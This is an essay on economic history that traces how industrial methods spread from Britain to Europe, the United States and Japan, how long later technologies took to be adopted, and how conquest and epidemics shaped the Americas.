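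In *Why Europe Grew Rich and Asia Did Not* (2011), Prasannan Parthasarathi argues that competition from Indian weavers was central to Britain's industrialization. Indian weavers made the best and cheapest cotton cloth in the world, and it was in demand in Europe, West Africa and the Americas. British manufacturers could not match it by hand, so they looked for machines that could, and Parliament protected them at home by restricting imports of Indian cloth. Indian producers had no comparable rival to catch up with. Britain also had a shortage of wood, which encouraged the use of coal, while India had no such shortage.

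This explains well why mechanization began with cotton spinning, but less well why it began in Britain, since France also restricted Indian cloth and had its own cotton industry. Indian competition also does not explain improvements in iron-making or the steam engine. Parthasarathi's related claim, that south Indian workers lived as well as British ones in the late eighteenth century, conflicts with the GDP estimates, although those cover India as a whole. His account of cotton does not depend on that claim, and it fits well with Allen's, because competing with low-paid Indian spinners would be hardest for a country with high wages.

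### How close other regions came

Several regions reached incomes of roughly $1,500 to $2,000 per head, which seems to be about as rich as a pre-industrial economy can get. The district around Kaifeng, the capital of Song China, reached about $1,850 around 1080, according to a summary by Broadberry and Guan on VoxChina. Italy had passed $1,600 by 1450, the Netherlands reached $1,800 by 1600, and the Yangtze delta may have done so by 1700. None of these regions was the first to industrialize, so parity in income around 1700 is weak evidence that the delta was close to industrial growth, especially as its income was high partly because so many people had died.

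The differences in trend are more informative. The share of English workers in farming fell from 58% in 1500 to 39% in 1700 and 32% in 1800. The share of men in farming hardly changed between 1734 and 1898, either in China as a whole or in the delta. Britain also kept the higher incomes that followed the Black Death, the plague that arrived in 1348, while the delta lost its gains as its population recovered. The Netherlands was much more like Britain, with 42% of its workers in farming in 1700, but its income per head grew by only 0.04% a year between 1600 and 1800.

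On this evidence, the delta was not about to industrialize in 1800. The case is stronger for a few places in north-western Europe, with Britain ahead by a margin that nobody can measure. The delta, Japan or some part of India might still have built an industrial economy of its own several centuries later. Eastern North America had thousands of years to start farming on its own before farming reached it from elsewhere. No region had that long to invent industry independently, because British machines and mechanics were crossing the Channel within a few decades. Industry may therefore have had a single origin as much because it spread quickly as because the right conditions were rare.

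## How industrial methods spread from Britain to Europe, the United States and Japan

In 1771 the manufacturer Richard Arkwright opened the first modern cotton-spinning mill, at Cromford in Derbyshire. *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark, 1987) lists similar mills in France by 1778, the Ruhr by 1784, the United States by 1791, Russia by 1793 and Belgium by 1799. A British firm shipped a steam-powered mill to Calcutta in 1817. But in 1911 Britain still had 40% of the world's factory cotton spindles and 81% of the net exports of cotton yarn and cloth. Much of Europe had its first mills within a generation, but most countries took far longer to build an industry that could compete with Britain's.

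### Britain's bans on emigration and machinery exports

A machine was of little use without people who could build, adjust and repair it. Much of their skill was tacit knowledge, learned through practice and impossible to write down fully, such as how a spinner's hands move at the machine. Parliament therefore tried to keep artisans and machines in Britain. An act of 1719 made it a crime to recruit artisans for work abroad, and from 1750 a recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison. Acts from 1774 banned exports of textile machinery and later of many metalworking tools.

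These bans, an early counterpart to today's controls on exports of AI chips, were hard to enforce. Artisans told port officials that they were farm workers. Smugglers took machines apart and hid the pieces among other goods. In the late 1790s Lieven Bauwens, a manufacturer from Ghent, smuggled out the parts of a spinning mule (a machine for making fine yarn) through Hamburg and recruited British workers to run it. Clark cites an estimate that about 2,000 British artisans had moved to the Continent by 1825.

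Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824, licensed exports of some machinery from 1825 and ended the remaining export restrictions in 1843. Clark dates the end of the emigration and machinery bans to 1825 and 1842. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, gives 1843 for both, which is nearly twenty years too late for the ban on emigration.

The bans did not prevent determined people from opening a first mill, but they may have slowed the industry's growth after that. Juhász points out that French manufacturers had blueprints and some English and Irish engineers, but lacked wide access to the experience that came with imported machines and workers. After the repeal, foreign investors could order a complete mill from Lancashire, with manuals and mechanics to set it up. By 1910 Lancashire firms supplied all or most of the textile machinery that manufacturers outside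 North America used.

### Samuel Slater and the Cockerills

Samuel Slater grew up in Derbyshire and was apprenticed to Jedediah Strutt, Arkwright's former partner, learning how spinning machines worked and how to manage a mill. In 1789 he sailed for New York without declaring his trade. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought machines that local craftsmen had copied from Arkwright's design, but nobody could make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them with local carpenters and ironworkers, and began spinning at Pawtucket in December 1790. Brown's family firm provided the money, and in 1793 the partners built a larger mill.

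People who had worked for Slater started their own mills. American spinning grew much faster after 1807, as a trade embargo and then a war with Britain kept out British yarn. Mechanized weaving arrived in a similar way. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills between 1810 and 1812 and studied the power loom. Back in Massachusetts, he and the mechanic Paul Moody built their own version, and by 1815 their factory at Waltham was spinning and weaving in the same building.

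William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, looked for work in Russia and Sweden before he reached Verviers, a wool town in what is now Belgium, in 1799. He built spinning machines for a local firm and in 1807 opened his own workshop in Liège. In 1817 his sons John and James bought a former palace at Seraing from the king of the Netherlands, who then ruled Belgium, and turned it into a steam engine works. In the 1820s they added a blast furnace that burned coke. The king became a partner, so the business relied on state capital as well as imported skill. In 1835 the works built a locomotive for Belgium's new railway.

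By then, countries no longer had to get British methods from Britain. Belgium was supplying machines to its neighbours, and the Cockerills had opened a machine works in Berlin with the encouragement of the Prussian government.

### Why the machines paid in some countries and not others

In the middle of the eighteenth century, Britain and France each spun about 3 million pounds of cotton yarn a year. By 1790, according to Juhász, Britain had 18,000 spinning jennies and France had 900. Lack of capital cannot explain the gap, because a jenny cost only about seven times a spinner's weekly wage.

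Allen argues that the early machines, both the spinning jenny and larger machinery, were profitable only where labour was expensive and coal was cheap. He estimates the annual return on an Arkwright mill at about 40% in Britain, less than 1% in India, and 9% in France, where investors could often earn more from other investments.

This changed because British engineers kept improving the machines for their own customers, which let latecomers skip the wasteful early versions. Early steam engines burned around 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, while the best pumping engines of the 1830s burned less than 3. Engines that had been economical only at coal mines became worth running where coal was expensive. Ironmaking followed a similar course. British experts helped the French smelt iron with coke at Le Creusot in 1785, but most French ironmasters went on using charcoal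 for decades. James Neilson's hot blast, a British invention of 1828, greatly reduced the fuel a furnace needed. It also allowed ironmasters to smelt with anthracite, the hard coal of Pennsylvania, where the Welsh ironmaster David Thomas built a successful furnace in 1840.

Allen's account explains why countries that knew about the machines still waited to adopt them, but it explains less well what happened once the machines were good enough. By the 1830s, textile workers in Alsace earned about 37% of the Manchester wage. Clark calculates that capital, machinery, repairs and power together would have had to cost 128% more in Alsace to cancel this advantage, but they actually cost about 70% more. A leading Alsatian manufacturer who reported on a visit to English mills in 1833 thought his region was behind only in the finest yarns. On these figures Alsace should have undersold Lancashire, but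 it still depended on tariffs.

### French cotton behind Napoleon's blockade

Experience is one possible reason for Britain's persistent lead. If manufacturers learn by producing, a country that starts late may never get the practice it needs, because cheaper imports take its customers. Temporary protection from imports could then make an industry competitive in the long run. This infant industry argument is hard to test because governments choose which industries to protect and usually protect them across the whole country at once.

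Napoleon's attempt to shut British goods out of Europe is a better test. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) compares regions of the French Empire before and after the wars of 1803 to 1815. Some British goods still got through the blockade, but traders had to take longer routes. British yarn for northern France now travelled through Germany or southern Europe, which sharply increased the region's effective distance from London. Routes to southern France changed much less. The north therefore received more protection from British competition, for reasons that had little to do with its own cotton industry.

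Juhász reconstructed the trade routes from twenty years of ship movements reported in the newspaper Lloyd's List, and counted mechanical spindles from handwritten industrial surveys. She found that the number of spindles had grown more where the cost of trading with Britain had risen more. In the 2015 version, the predicted difference in growth between a region at the 25th percentile of protection and one at the 75th was about as large as the average region's spinning capacity at the end of the blockade.

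The effect also lasted. Each additional spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with about three more spindles in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Industrial output per person was higher in these regions around 1860, but not later. According to the draft, their spinning firms also produced more per worker thirty years after the wars.

This is strong evidence that protection changed where in France people spun cotton, but weaker evidence that France as a whole gained, since some of the northern growth may have come at the expense of the south, where spinning declined. France also kept tariffs on British cotton after 1815, so the survival of the northern mills does not prove that they could have survived free trade. Two other facts suggest a national gain. French cotton exports rose after the wars, even relative to Britain's. According to Juhász (2014), an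 earlier version of the study, France and Belgium also still had larger cotton-spinning industries in 1850 than Continental countries that the blockade had not protected.

### Gerschenkron's account of late industrializers

France began only a little behind Britain. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries that began far behind did not simply repeat Britain's path. British manufacturers had started small and paid for expansion out of profits. By the mid-nineteenth century, a railway or a modern ironworks cost far more than most families or partnerships could raise, so a latecomer needed some substitute for the wealth Britain had built up gradually.

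Gerschenkron thought large banks provided this substitute in Germany by making long-term loans to industrial firms and helping to manage them. Russia was poorer, and few people there trusted banks with their savings. The state therefore taxed the peasants heavily and spent the money on railways and heavy industry, especially in the 1890s. Gerschenkron expected countries that started later to grow faster once they began, because they had more existing technology to borrow. He also expected them to build larger plants, concentrate on heavy industry and hold down consumption.

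The theory fits Germany and Russia, the cases it was based on, better than some others. Belgium was the least backward country on the Continent, but large banks helped finance its industry from early on. Japan was poorer than Russia, yet silk and cotton led its early growth. It is also hard to tell which government policies worked. Juhász and Steinwender, in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, describe many kinds of nineteenth-century policies meant to encourage industry, and note that few studies evaluate their effects.

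Gerschenkron also argued that labour in poor countries was often not really cheap, despite low wages, because few people there were used to regular factory work. A low-wage country could therefore have good reason to buy labour-saving machines, which conflicts with Allen's explanation.

### The same machines with six times the workers

Clark's study of cotton mills around 1910 is directly relevant to this claim. Mills across the world used very similar equipment, so he could compare how much of it each worker tended. He converted spindles and looms into a common unit, the loom-equivalent. The last column of the table shows the weekly wage bill for tending as much machinery as one English worker did.

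| Region | Weekly wage | Loom-equivalents per worker | Wage bill for one English worker's machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | $6.04 |
| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | $5.00 |
| Germany | $3.80 | 1.28 | $6.06 |
| France | $3.70 | 1.11 | $6.80 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | $3.08 |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | $3.18 |
| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | $2.30 |

Wages differed between countries by a factor of 16, but the labour cost of running the same machinery differed by a factor of only about 3. German and French mills paid their workers less than English mills did but spent more on labour for the same equipment. Japan, India and China were the only low-wage countries where the labour cost of running the same machinery was also much lower, and the only ones that competed with Britain in open markets.

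Perhaps managers in poor countries hired more workers because labour was cheap and they wanted to get more out of each expensive machine. Clark worked out how far this could go. If the extra workers raise output per machine by a share u, hiring them pays only up to the point where

workers per machine, relative to Britain = 1 + u(1 + z × British wage / local wage)

Here z is the interest cost of machinery divided by the cost of labour in Britain, or about 0.23. Chinese mills got less output per machine than British ones in 1910, but Clark assumed in their favour that they got 15% more, roughly their advantage in the 1920s. The formula then gives 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 0.23 × 5.00/0.54), or about 1.5 times as many workers as in Britain, whereas Chinese mills actually used 4.25 times as many.

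He also found that management and experience did not explain the gap in how much machinery each worker tended. In 1895, 27 of the 55 mill managers in Bombay were British. Mills in the American South expanded almost as fast as those in China and hired farm families with no factory experience, but each worker tended more than five times as much machinery as a worker in China. The workers' background did not explain the gap either. More than a quarter of workers in the cotton mills of the northern United States were Polish, Portuguese, Greek or Italian, and they worked at American levels, although mills in their home countries needed three to six times as many people per machine.

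Clark concluded that something in the local environment, probably culture, limited how much work people did. Visitors to Indian mills reported that workers could have tended more machines but refused to, and an attempt to make them tend more led to a large strike in Bombay in 1928.

Bishnupriya Gupta disputes this explanation for India. Her *Wages, unions, and labour productivity* (2010) argues that a surplus of farm workers kept wages low, which allowed badly managed mills to survive. If workers' resistance were the main problem, mills with unions should have been the most overstaffed. But in *Unions, Wages and Labour Productivity*, she used data on individual firms and found that unionized mills in Bombay and Ahmedabad employed fewer workers per machine than mills in regions without unions. Her *Work and Efficiency in Cotton Mills* also suggests that poor food and living conditions may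 have left workers physically unable to work harder. Clark had considered this possibility. Male factory workers in India weighed about 105 pounds on average, but he thought most tasks needed little strength and employers could cheaply have fed their workers better.

Clark's figures are convincing evidence that buying British machines did not bring British productivity, but his explanation is much less secure. "Culture" is mostly a name for whatever was left after he rejected other causes, and surplus labour and tolerance of poor management are local conditions too. Gupta's comparison within India is more direct evidence that the unions were not to blame, although Bombay's mills may have differed from others in more than their unions.

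### Japan's state factories

American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and treaties then limited its import duties to about 5%, so Japan could not protect its manufacturers with high tariffs as France could. In 1868 reformers overthrew the shogunate, the military government that had ruled since the 1600s, and took power in the name of Emperor Meiji. They wanted Western industry quickly and at first tried to build much of it themselves.

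The Japanese government's best-known factory, the Tomioka silk mill, opened in 1872 with French machinery and a French engineer, Paul Brunat, in charge. It trained hundreds of young women, some of whom went on to teach in other mills, but it often lost money. The government's ironworks at Kamaishi opened in 1880 with large British furnaces, ran short of charcoal, failed to switch to coke and closed within three years. A merchant, Tanaka Chōbei, later bought the site and made iron there in much smaller furnaces.

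Japan's early cotton mills also did badly. The first opened at Kagoshima in 1867, with machines that a regional lord had imported from Lancashire. Around 1880 the government set up two model mills and helped private owners buy British equipment for others, each with 2,000 spindles. These mills were too small to run efficiently, many relied on rivers that did not always supply enough power, and most struggled to make a profit.

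During the 1880s the Japanese government sold many of its factories and mines, often cheaply, to business houses such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi. Most of the state factories had failed commercially, but they had trained workers, and private investors could avoid repeating their mistakes. The Osaka Cotton Spinning Company, which began production in 1883, had private shareholders and 10,500 steam-powered spindles. Its engineer, Yamanobe Takeo, had studied in London and worked in a Lancashire mill. The company ran its machines day and night, soon made large profits and attracted many imitators.

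### Foreign engineers, students abroad and cheaper machines

The Japanese government spent heavily on foreign experts as well as factories. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, report that it hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who worked a total of 9,506 years, or about four years each. English speakers provided 59% of this time. More than half of the total was spent in education and in ministries that built railways, telegraphs and other public works. In 1876 foreign staff accounted for about 2% of government spending.

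Japanese people also went abroad to learn. In 1871 around a hundred officials and students left on the Iwakura Mission, a two-year tour of Western countries, and the state paid for many others to study overseas. At home, the Imperial College of Engineering, under the Scottish engineer Henry Dyer, taught in English from British manuals and sent its students to work in mines and companies. Between 1874 and 1890, school enrolment rose from 40% to 91% of boys and from 15% to 72% of girls. A new land tax paid for much of this. By 1884 the Japanese government raised about eight times as much tax per person as the Chinese government.

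As local people learned how the machines worked, they changed them to suit Japan, where labour was cheap and capital expensive. Silk producers in the Suwa district replaced much of the metal in French-style equipment with wood and pottery, and used water wheels instead of steam engines. Their mills cost a small fraction of what the Tomioka mill had cost. In cotton, Gaun Tokimune invented a simple wooden spinning machine in the 1870s, and Toyoda Sakichi built a cheap power loom of wood and iron in the 1890s.

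The larger cotton mills kept imported machinery but used it differently. From the late 1880s they bought ring frames, which needed less skill than mules, and hired young women to run them. They also mixed cheaper kinds of cotton. By 1910 a Japanese mill ran for about 6,500 hours a year and an English one for fewer than 2,800, so each yen invested in machinery produced far more yarn. The economist Serguey Braguinsky found that in the 1890s, mills with at least one college-educated engineer were more productive and earned higher returns than those without. Successful mills could afford engineers more easily, so training may not explain the whole difference.

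Juhász and colleagues use Clark's figures to show how far Japan had caught up by 1910. Its output per machine was 96% of the British level in spinning and 98% in weaving, compared with 79% and 66% in China. Japanese mills were using their machines almost as well as British mills, but they still employed nearly four times as many workers per machine, and their workers took much longer to become as productive as Britain's.

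### Technical books in Japanese

Egypt, Turkey and China also hired foreign engineers in the nineteenth century. Juhász and colleagues think Japan did better because its people could read about Western technology in their own language. They searched library catalogues for books on industry, technology, commerce and farming in 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic, and not many more were in Japanese.

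Translators into Japanese first needed a shared vocabulary for things such as steam engines and telegraphs. The adviser who helped establish the Kagoshima mill had to send an English book on cotton spinning away for translation into Dutch, which took a year. Government translators began to provide this vocabulary with an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. They built new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew, so the telegraph became *denshin*, or "electric message". Private publishers had little reason to pay for this work because rivals could copy it. At least 74% of the identified translators of technical books worked for the government. Japan's national library holds 706 technical books in Japanese published by the end of 1880 and 2,823 published by the end of 1890.

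Manufactured goods made up about 20% of Japan's exports in 1883 and about 60% in 1896. To test whether books contributed, the researchers asked whether the industries with most to learn from British technology grew fastest. They collected 460 English-language manuals and compared the words used for each industry with those in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852:

relevance = (P · M) / (|P| |M|)

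P and M are lists of how often each word or two-word phrase appears in the patents and in an industry's manuals, with less weight on common words. The score is 0 if they share no words and 1 if they use them in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored 0.146, the highest of any industry, and lead scored 0.007. The researchers then compared these scores with the growth of exports between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, using trade data for 93 industries in 37 countries and colonies.

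In Japan, when an industry's score was one standard deviation higher, its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity 1.2 points faster. Elsewhere, industries with higher scores had slower export growth on average. The timing also fits, since Japan showed the same negative pattern as other poor countries between 1875 and 1880, before most of the translations. The relationship turned positive around 1890 and was statistically clear by 1895, though Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and had carried out most of its reforms by 1875. The results held when the researchers left out raw materials, textiles or exports to Asia.

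The evidence is weaker for countries speaking the four main technical languages. The researchers say these countries showed a similar but smaller effect. The relationship was −7.0 in other countries outside Japan and 7.8 points more positive in these countries, so the net effect was close to zero, at less than one point a year.

The effects of translation are also hard to separate from those of training. The first graduates of the engineering college started work around 1880 and would have helped the same industries, but they had studied in English, as Yamanobe had, and did not need translated books. The study is good evidence that technical knowledge drove Japan's industrial growth, but not of how much of that knowledge came from books in Japanese. The researchers regard such books as necessary but not sufficient. China went from about 1,000 technical books in 1950 to over 30,000 by the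 early 1960s, while its income per person hardly rose.

### From first mills to sustained growth

The table compares the date of each country's first mechanized cotton mill with the date its sustained industrial growth began. The mill dates mostly come from Clark's list, and Germany's is for the Ruhr. The growth dates mark the start of what the economist W. W. Rostow called the "take-off" in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960).

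| Country | First mill | Years after Cromford | Start of sustained growth | Years from first mill to sustained growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1771 | 0 | 1783 | 12 |
| France | 1778 | 7 | 1830 | 52 |
| Germany | 1784 | 13 | 1850 | 66 |
| United States | 1790 | 19 | 1843 | 53 |
| Belgium | 1799 | 28 | 1833 | 34 |
| Japan | 1867 | 96 | 1878 | 11 |

Rostow's dates are convenient because he applied one definition to every country, but they suggest sharper breaks than most later historians accept. American manufacturing was growing quickly well before 1843. Japan's date is probably too early. Its income per person grew by 0.6% a year from 1870 to 1885 and by 1.4% from 1885 to 1900, and recent estimates show Japan starting to catch up with Britain only around 1890. With a starting date between 1885 and 1890, the last figure for Japan would be about 20 years, still well below the figures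 for Western Europe and the United States. Japan began almost a century after Britain, when the machines were much better and their makers were free to sell them.

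## How long new technologies took to arrive and to come into wide use

In France, Germany and the United States, sustained industrial growth began more than 50 years after the first cotton mill opened. Economists have measured the same two stages, arrival and wider use, for dozens of other technologies. The first is the adoption lag, the time between invention and first use. The second is the rise in intensity of use, which is how widely people in a country use the technology once it has arrived.

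### Measuring arrival and use

The oldest method is to count users. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers switched to hybrid maize seed. The share of maize land they planted with it followed an S-shaped curve:

share = K / (1 + e^−(m + st))

Here K is the ceiling, s is the speed of the switch and m places the curve in time. The share reaches half of K when t = −m/s. Measuring adoption as a share works well for seed, which a farmer either plants in a field or does not. It works less well for electricity, because two countries with power in every factory can use very different amounts of it. Counting users also requires surveys of individual farms or firms, which few countries have.

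Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn collected national totals instead, such as the number of computers or the tonnes of steel from electric furnaces. Their CHAT dataset covers 104 technologies in 161 countries over the past 200 years. The records often begin after a technology arrived, so researchers have to infer the arrival date from how use grew later. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give a simple version of the curve they fit:

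ln(use) = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The slope of the curve is b plus c divided by that number. The second part of the slope is therefore ten times as large after five years as after 50. If b and c are the same everywhere, a country where use is still rising steeply must have started recently.

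A longer lag shifts the curve to the right, and a lower value of a shifts it down. The value of a sets each country's long-run level of use relative to other countries, although use keeps growing at rate b and has no fixed ceiling. Researchers also adjust for income, because richer countries buy more of almost everything.

### Steamships in four countries

In a draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) use the tonnage of each country's steam and motor merchant ships as an example. They count time from 1788, the date of the first American steamboat patent. The last column shows how much of the variation in tonnage the fitted curve explains.

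| Country | Estimated adoption | Lag in years | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1813 | 25 | 95% |
| Argentina | 1868 | 80 | 96% |
| Japan | 1901 | 113 | 14% |
| Nigeria | 1959 | 171 | 85% |

None of these estimates reliably dates a country's first steamship. Robert Fulton's steamboat was carrying passengers on the Hudson in 1807, and Japanese companies were running fleets of steamships by the 1880s. The curve fits Japan badly because the Second World War destroyed most of its merchant fleet. The Nigerian government founded a national shipping line in 1959, but British steamships had been calling at Nigerian ports for about a century by then. The Nigerian estimate therefore probably reflects when Nigerians came to own steamships much more than when steamships began to carry their trade.

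Comin and Hobijn describe the American estimate as the adoption date that best matches the whole pattern of use, and this description fits the other three estimates too. Estimated lags tend to be longer than the time to first use. In a later study, nine-tenths of the lags for cotton spindles exceed 58 years, counting from the spinning mule of 1779, yet at least five countries had mechanized mills within 28 years of Cromford, which used a slightly older machine. A true date of first use could instead be misleadingly early, since it might record a single mill that soon closed.

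### Newer inventions arrived sooner

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds an average lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. An earlier draft gives an average of 47 years, so its more detailed figures may also differ slightly from the final ones. In the draft, steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers or the post-war growth of trade.

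The draft also shows slow regions catching up. Sub-Saharan Africa adopted the telegraph 30 years later than the average country and the telephone 10 years later, but the most recent technologies only one or two years later. Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan were often slower than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted later ones about as fast as the rich countries did.

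If a country adopts every technology 42 years after the leader but is otherwise identical, its income today equals the leader's income 42 years ago. If incomes grow by 0.2% a year, as they did in Western Europe before it industrialized, the country is about 8% poorer than the leader. At 2% a year, it is less than half as rich. Using this kind of calculation, Comin and Hobijn attribute at least 25% of the differences in income between countries to how late they adopt technologies.

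### The gap in use grew wider

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, also measured intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although Japan is one of them, with the rest of the world. The table gives their trend-line values for technologies invented in three different years.

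| Year of invention | Lag, Western countries | Lag, other countries | Intensity in other countries (Western = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

New technologies reached poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in how much people used them grew. The index of intensity of use reflects the productivity loss that would, in the model, explain why a country uses less of a technology than expected at its income level. A 1% lower index means about 4.6% less output from the technology, so an index of 50% implies far less than half the expected use.

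The average index for non-Western countries is about 36%. Comin and Mestieri give it as 47%, but their table shows that their average includes the Western countries, which are at 100% by definition.

The gap has widened much less consistently than lags have shortened. The year of invention explains 41% of the variation in lags outside the West but only 11% of the variation in intensity. The average index across all countries is 27% for cars, invented in 1885, and 78% for kidney transplants, from 1954.

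Comin and Mestieri then estimated how much of the income gap these trends could produce. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the gap grew by a factor of 3.9. In their simulation, the growth rate of the best available technology jumps in 1765, and each group of countries benefits according to how long it takes to adopt new technologies and how intensively it uses them. Western growth hardly changes until about 1830, and growth elsewhere takes off only around 1870. The simulated income gap grows by a factor of 2.95, about 75% of the actual 3.9. Other reasonable assumptions give factors from 2.5 to 3.3, or 64% to 84%.

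Longer adoption lags account for about half of the simulated income divergence between rich and poor countries up to 1900. After that, shrinking lags helped poor countries. If intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income gap in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

These results do not show that low use made countries poor. The index reflects everything that holds back a particular technology, including bad roads, scarce credit, taxes and lobbying by its competitors. It could also reflect poverty, if people buy cars only once they have paid for food. The main estimates assume that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. When Comin and Mestieri let demand rise faster than income, the simulation still produced 67% of the divergence, so this effect of poverty is probably not the whole explanation. They could not explain why the gap in use widened.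 The amount of capital a technology needs did not account for it, and they note that the quality of institutions had become more similar across countries.

### Mobile networks, electric cars and missing estimates

In 2026 Fink and colleagues extended the dataset to 31 technologies, adding wind and solar power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. The average lag hardly changed, at 41 years. For technologies invented before 1990, intensity of use in developing countries fell behind by 0.29% for each year later that a technology was invented, compared with 0.50% in the earlier study.

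For newer technologies, they report that the gap is closing. Average intensity was 110% of the rich-country level for 2G networks, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. However, these figures count everyone who lives within range of a signal, including people without a phone. The average was 43% for mobile phones themselves and 44% for the internet. The network figures are good evidence that networks now reach poor countries quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether people there use them as much as people in rich countries do.

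The length of a lag also depends on which event counts as the invention. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973 and find an average lag of 37 years. Electric cars were on the road in the 1890s, and counting from then would add about 80 years to the electric car's lag.

Many of the fitted curves give very imprecise adoption dates or impossible ones, such as decades before the technology was invented. Fink and colleagues discarded 958 of their 2,233 estimates for this reason, including those for 90 of the 139 countries with telephone data. Comin and Hobijn discarded 442 of 1,278 in their draft. They explain that the method often fails where records start late, or where a civil war or the end of colonial rule disrupted the usual pattern. The averages therefore probably underrepresent countries with the most troubled histories.

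The data also leave out failed technologies. Comin and Mestieri chose 25 technologies that were well documented in both rich and poor countries, which excludes any that never spread far. We should therefore expect an average lag of about 40 years only for successful inventions, which are a minority.

### When whole economies changed

A country can have railways and telephones while most of its people still farm by hand. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2025), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, therefore date each country's transition from its farm employment. In their model, everyone farms at first, with limited land, so extra workers add less and less. Once other work pays as well as farming, people begin to leave, and the share who farm then falls by a constant percentage each year. A few recent decades of data are enough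 to work back to the year when the share would have been 100%:

start of transition = t − ln(h) / g

Here h is the farming share in year t, and g is the yearly change in its logarithm, which is negative. In the United States the share falls by about 3.1% a year. Since it was 1.2% in 2016, the calculated start is about 141 years earlier, in 1875.

| Country | Estimated start of transition | Years after Britain |
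|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1812 | 0 |
| Japan | 1874 | 62 |
| United States | 1875 | 63 |
| France | 1889 | 77 |
| Belgium | 1900 | 88 |
| Germany | 1908 | 96 |
| Brazil | 1930 | 118 |
| India | 1965 | 153 |
| China | 1977 | 165 |

Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke estimated these dates without income data, so they could use that data to check them. British and American income per person grew faster after the estimated start than before. The dates for Britain, Japan and China are also close to those historians would choose.

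Even so, the central assumption is clearly wrong for Britain. The method implies that everyone in Britain farmed in 1812, but only about a third of English workers farmed in 1800. Belgium was exporting machinery in the 1830s, yet its estimated transition comes after Japan's. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke concede that some European dates may be a few decades late, and they call France an anomaly. They also left out countries such as Uruguay and Botswana, where the farming share rose between 1991 and 2022, because the formula would place their transitions in the future. The dates are useful for distinguishing nineteenth-century transitions from twentieth-century ones, but not for ranking countries within Europe.

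For the 38 developing countries in the study, the estimated transition dates range from 1938 for Sri Lanka to 1992 for Rwanda. India's estimated transition came nearly 150 years after Calcutta's steam-powered mill of 1817. Data on factory output broadly agree with these estimates. In *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Poor Periphery 1870–2007*, Agustín Bénétrix, Kevin O'Rourke and Jeffrey Williamson (2015) traced manufacturing growth in Latin America, Asia, Africa, the Middle East and the poorer parts of Europe. They found that rapid growth began in some of these countries in the late nineteenth century but was most widespread between 1950 and 1973, when many governments were protecting their own manufacturers from imports.

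## Conquest, colonial rule and forced opening

Britain controlled India for nearly all of the 150 years between the country's first steam-powered mill and its move out of farming. Many other late industrializers were also colonies, or traded under treaties that foreign navies had forced on them. Force could help or hinder the spread of industry. European settlers took new methods to places whose inhabitants had died or lost their land. Colonial governments drafted workers, and slave traders carried people away. Warships opened ports to machine-made goods, and some colonial rulers built railways and factories for their own purposes.

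Most of the research compares places that force affected more with places it affected less. It can show that one district or country did worse than its neighbours, but not what a whole continent would have been like without conquest.

### Epidemics and settlers in the Americas

Nobody counted the people of the Americas before Europeans arrived. Historians estimate the 1492 population from tribute lists, baptisms, army sizes and the remains of houses, and their totals range from about 8 million to 112 million. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) added up 119 published regional estimates in every possible combination. Their best estimate was 60.5 million, and half of the combinations fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They did not judge the quality of the estimates, so this range shows how much historians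 disagree, not how accurate the estimates are. For the island of Hispaniola alone, estimates run from 60,000 to 8 million, although they draw on the same eyewitness report.

By 1600 about 6 million people were left in the Americas. On these figures, about 54.5 million had died, or 90% of the population. The World Economic Forum's plain-language summary of the research, *European colonisation of the Americas might have caused global cooling* (2019), gives 56 million deaths, around 10% of the world's population at the time. The loss is best documented in central Mexico, where a census counted 2.7 million people in 1568, and in the Inca heartland, where about 670,000 remained in 1620 out of perhaps 9 million.

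Such a high death rate is believable because the epidemics came one after another. Smallpox, measles, influenza and typhus were all new to the Americas. Koch and colleagues point out that a new disease often killed about 30% of a population. Eight such epidemics in a row would leave about 6% of the population alive (0.7⁸). War, enslavement, forced relocation and hunger killed many others, and made the diseases deadlier by leaving too few healthy people to harvest food or nurse the sick.

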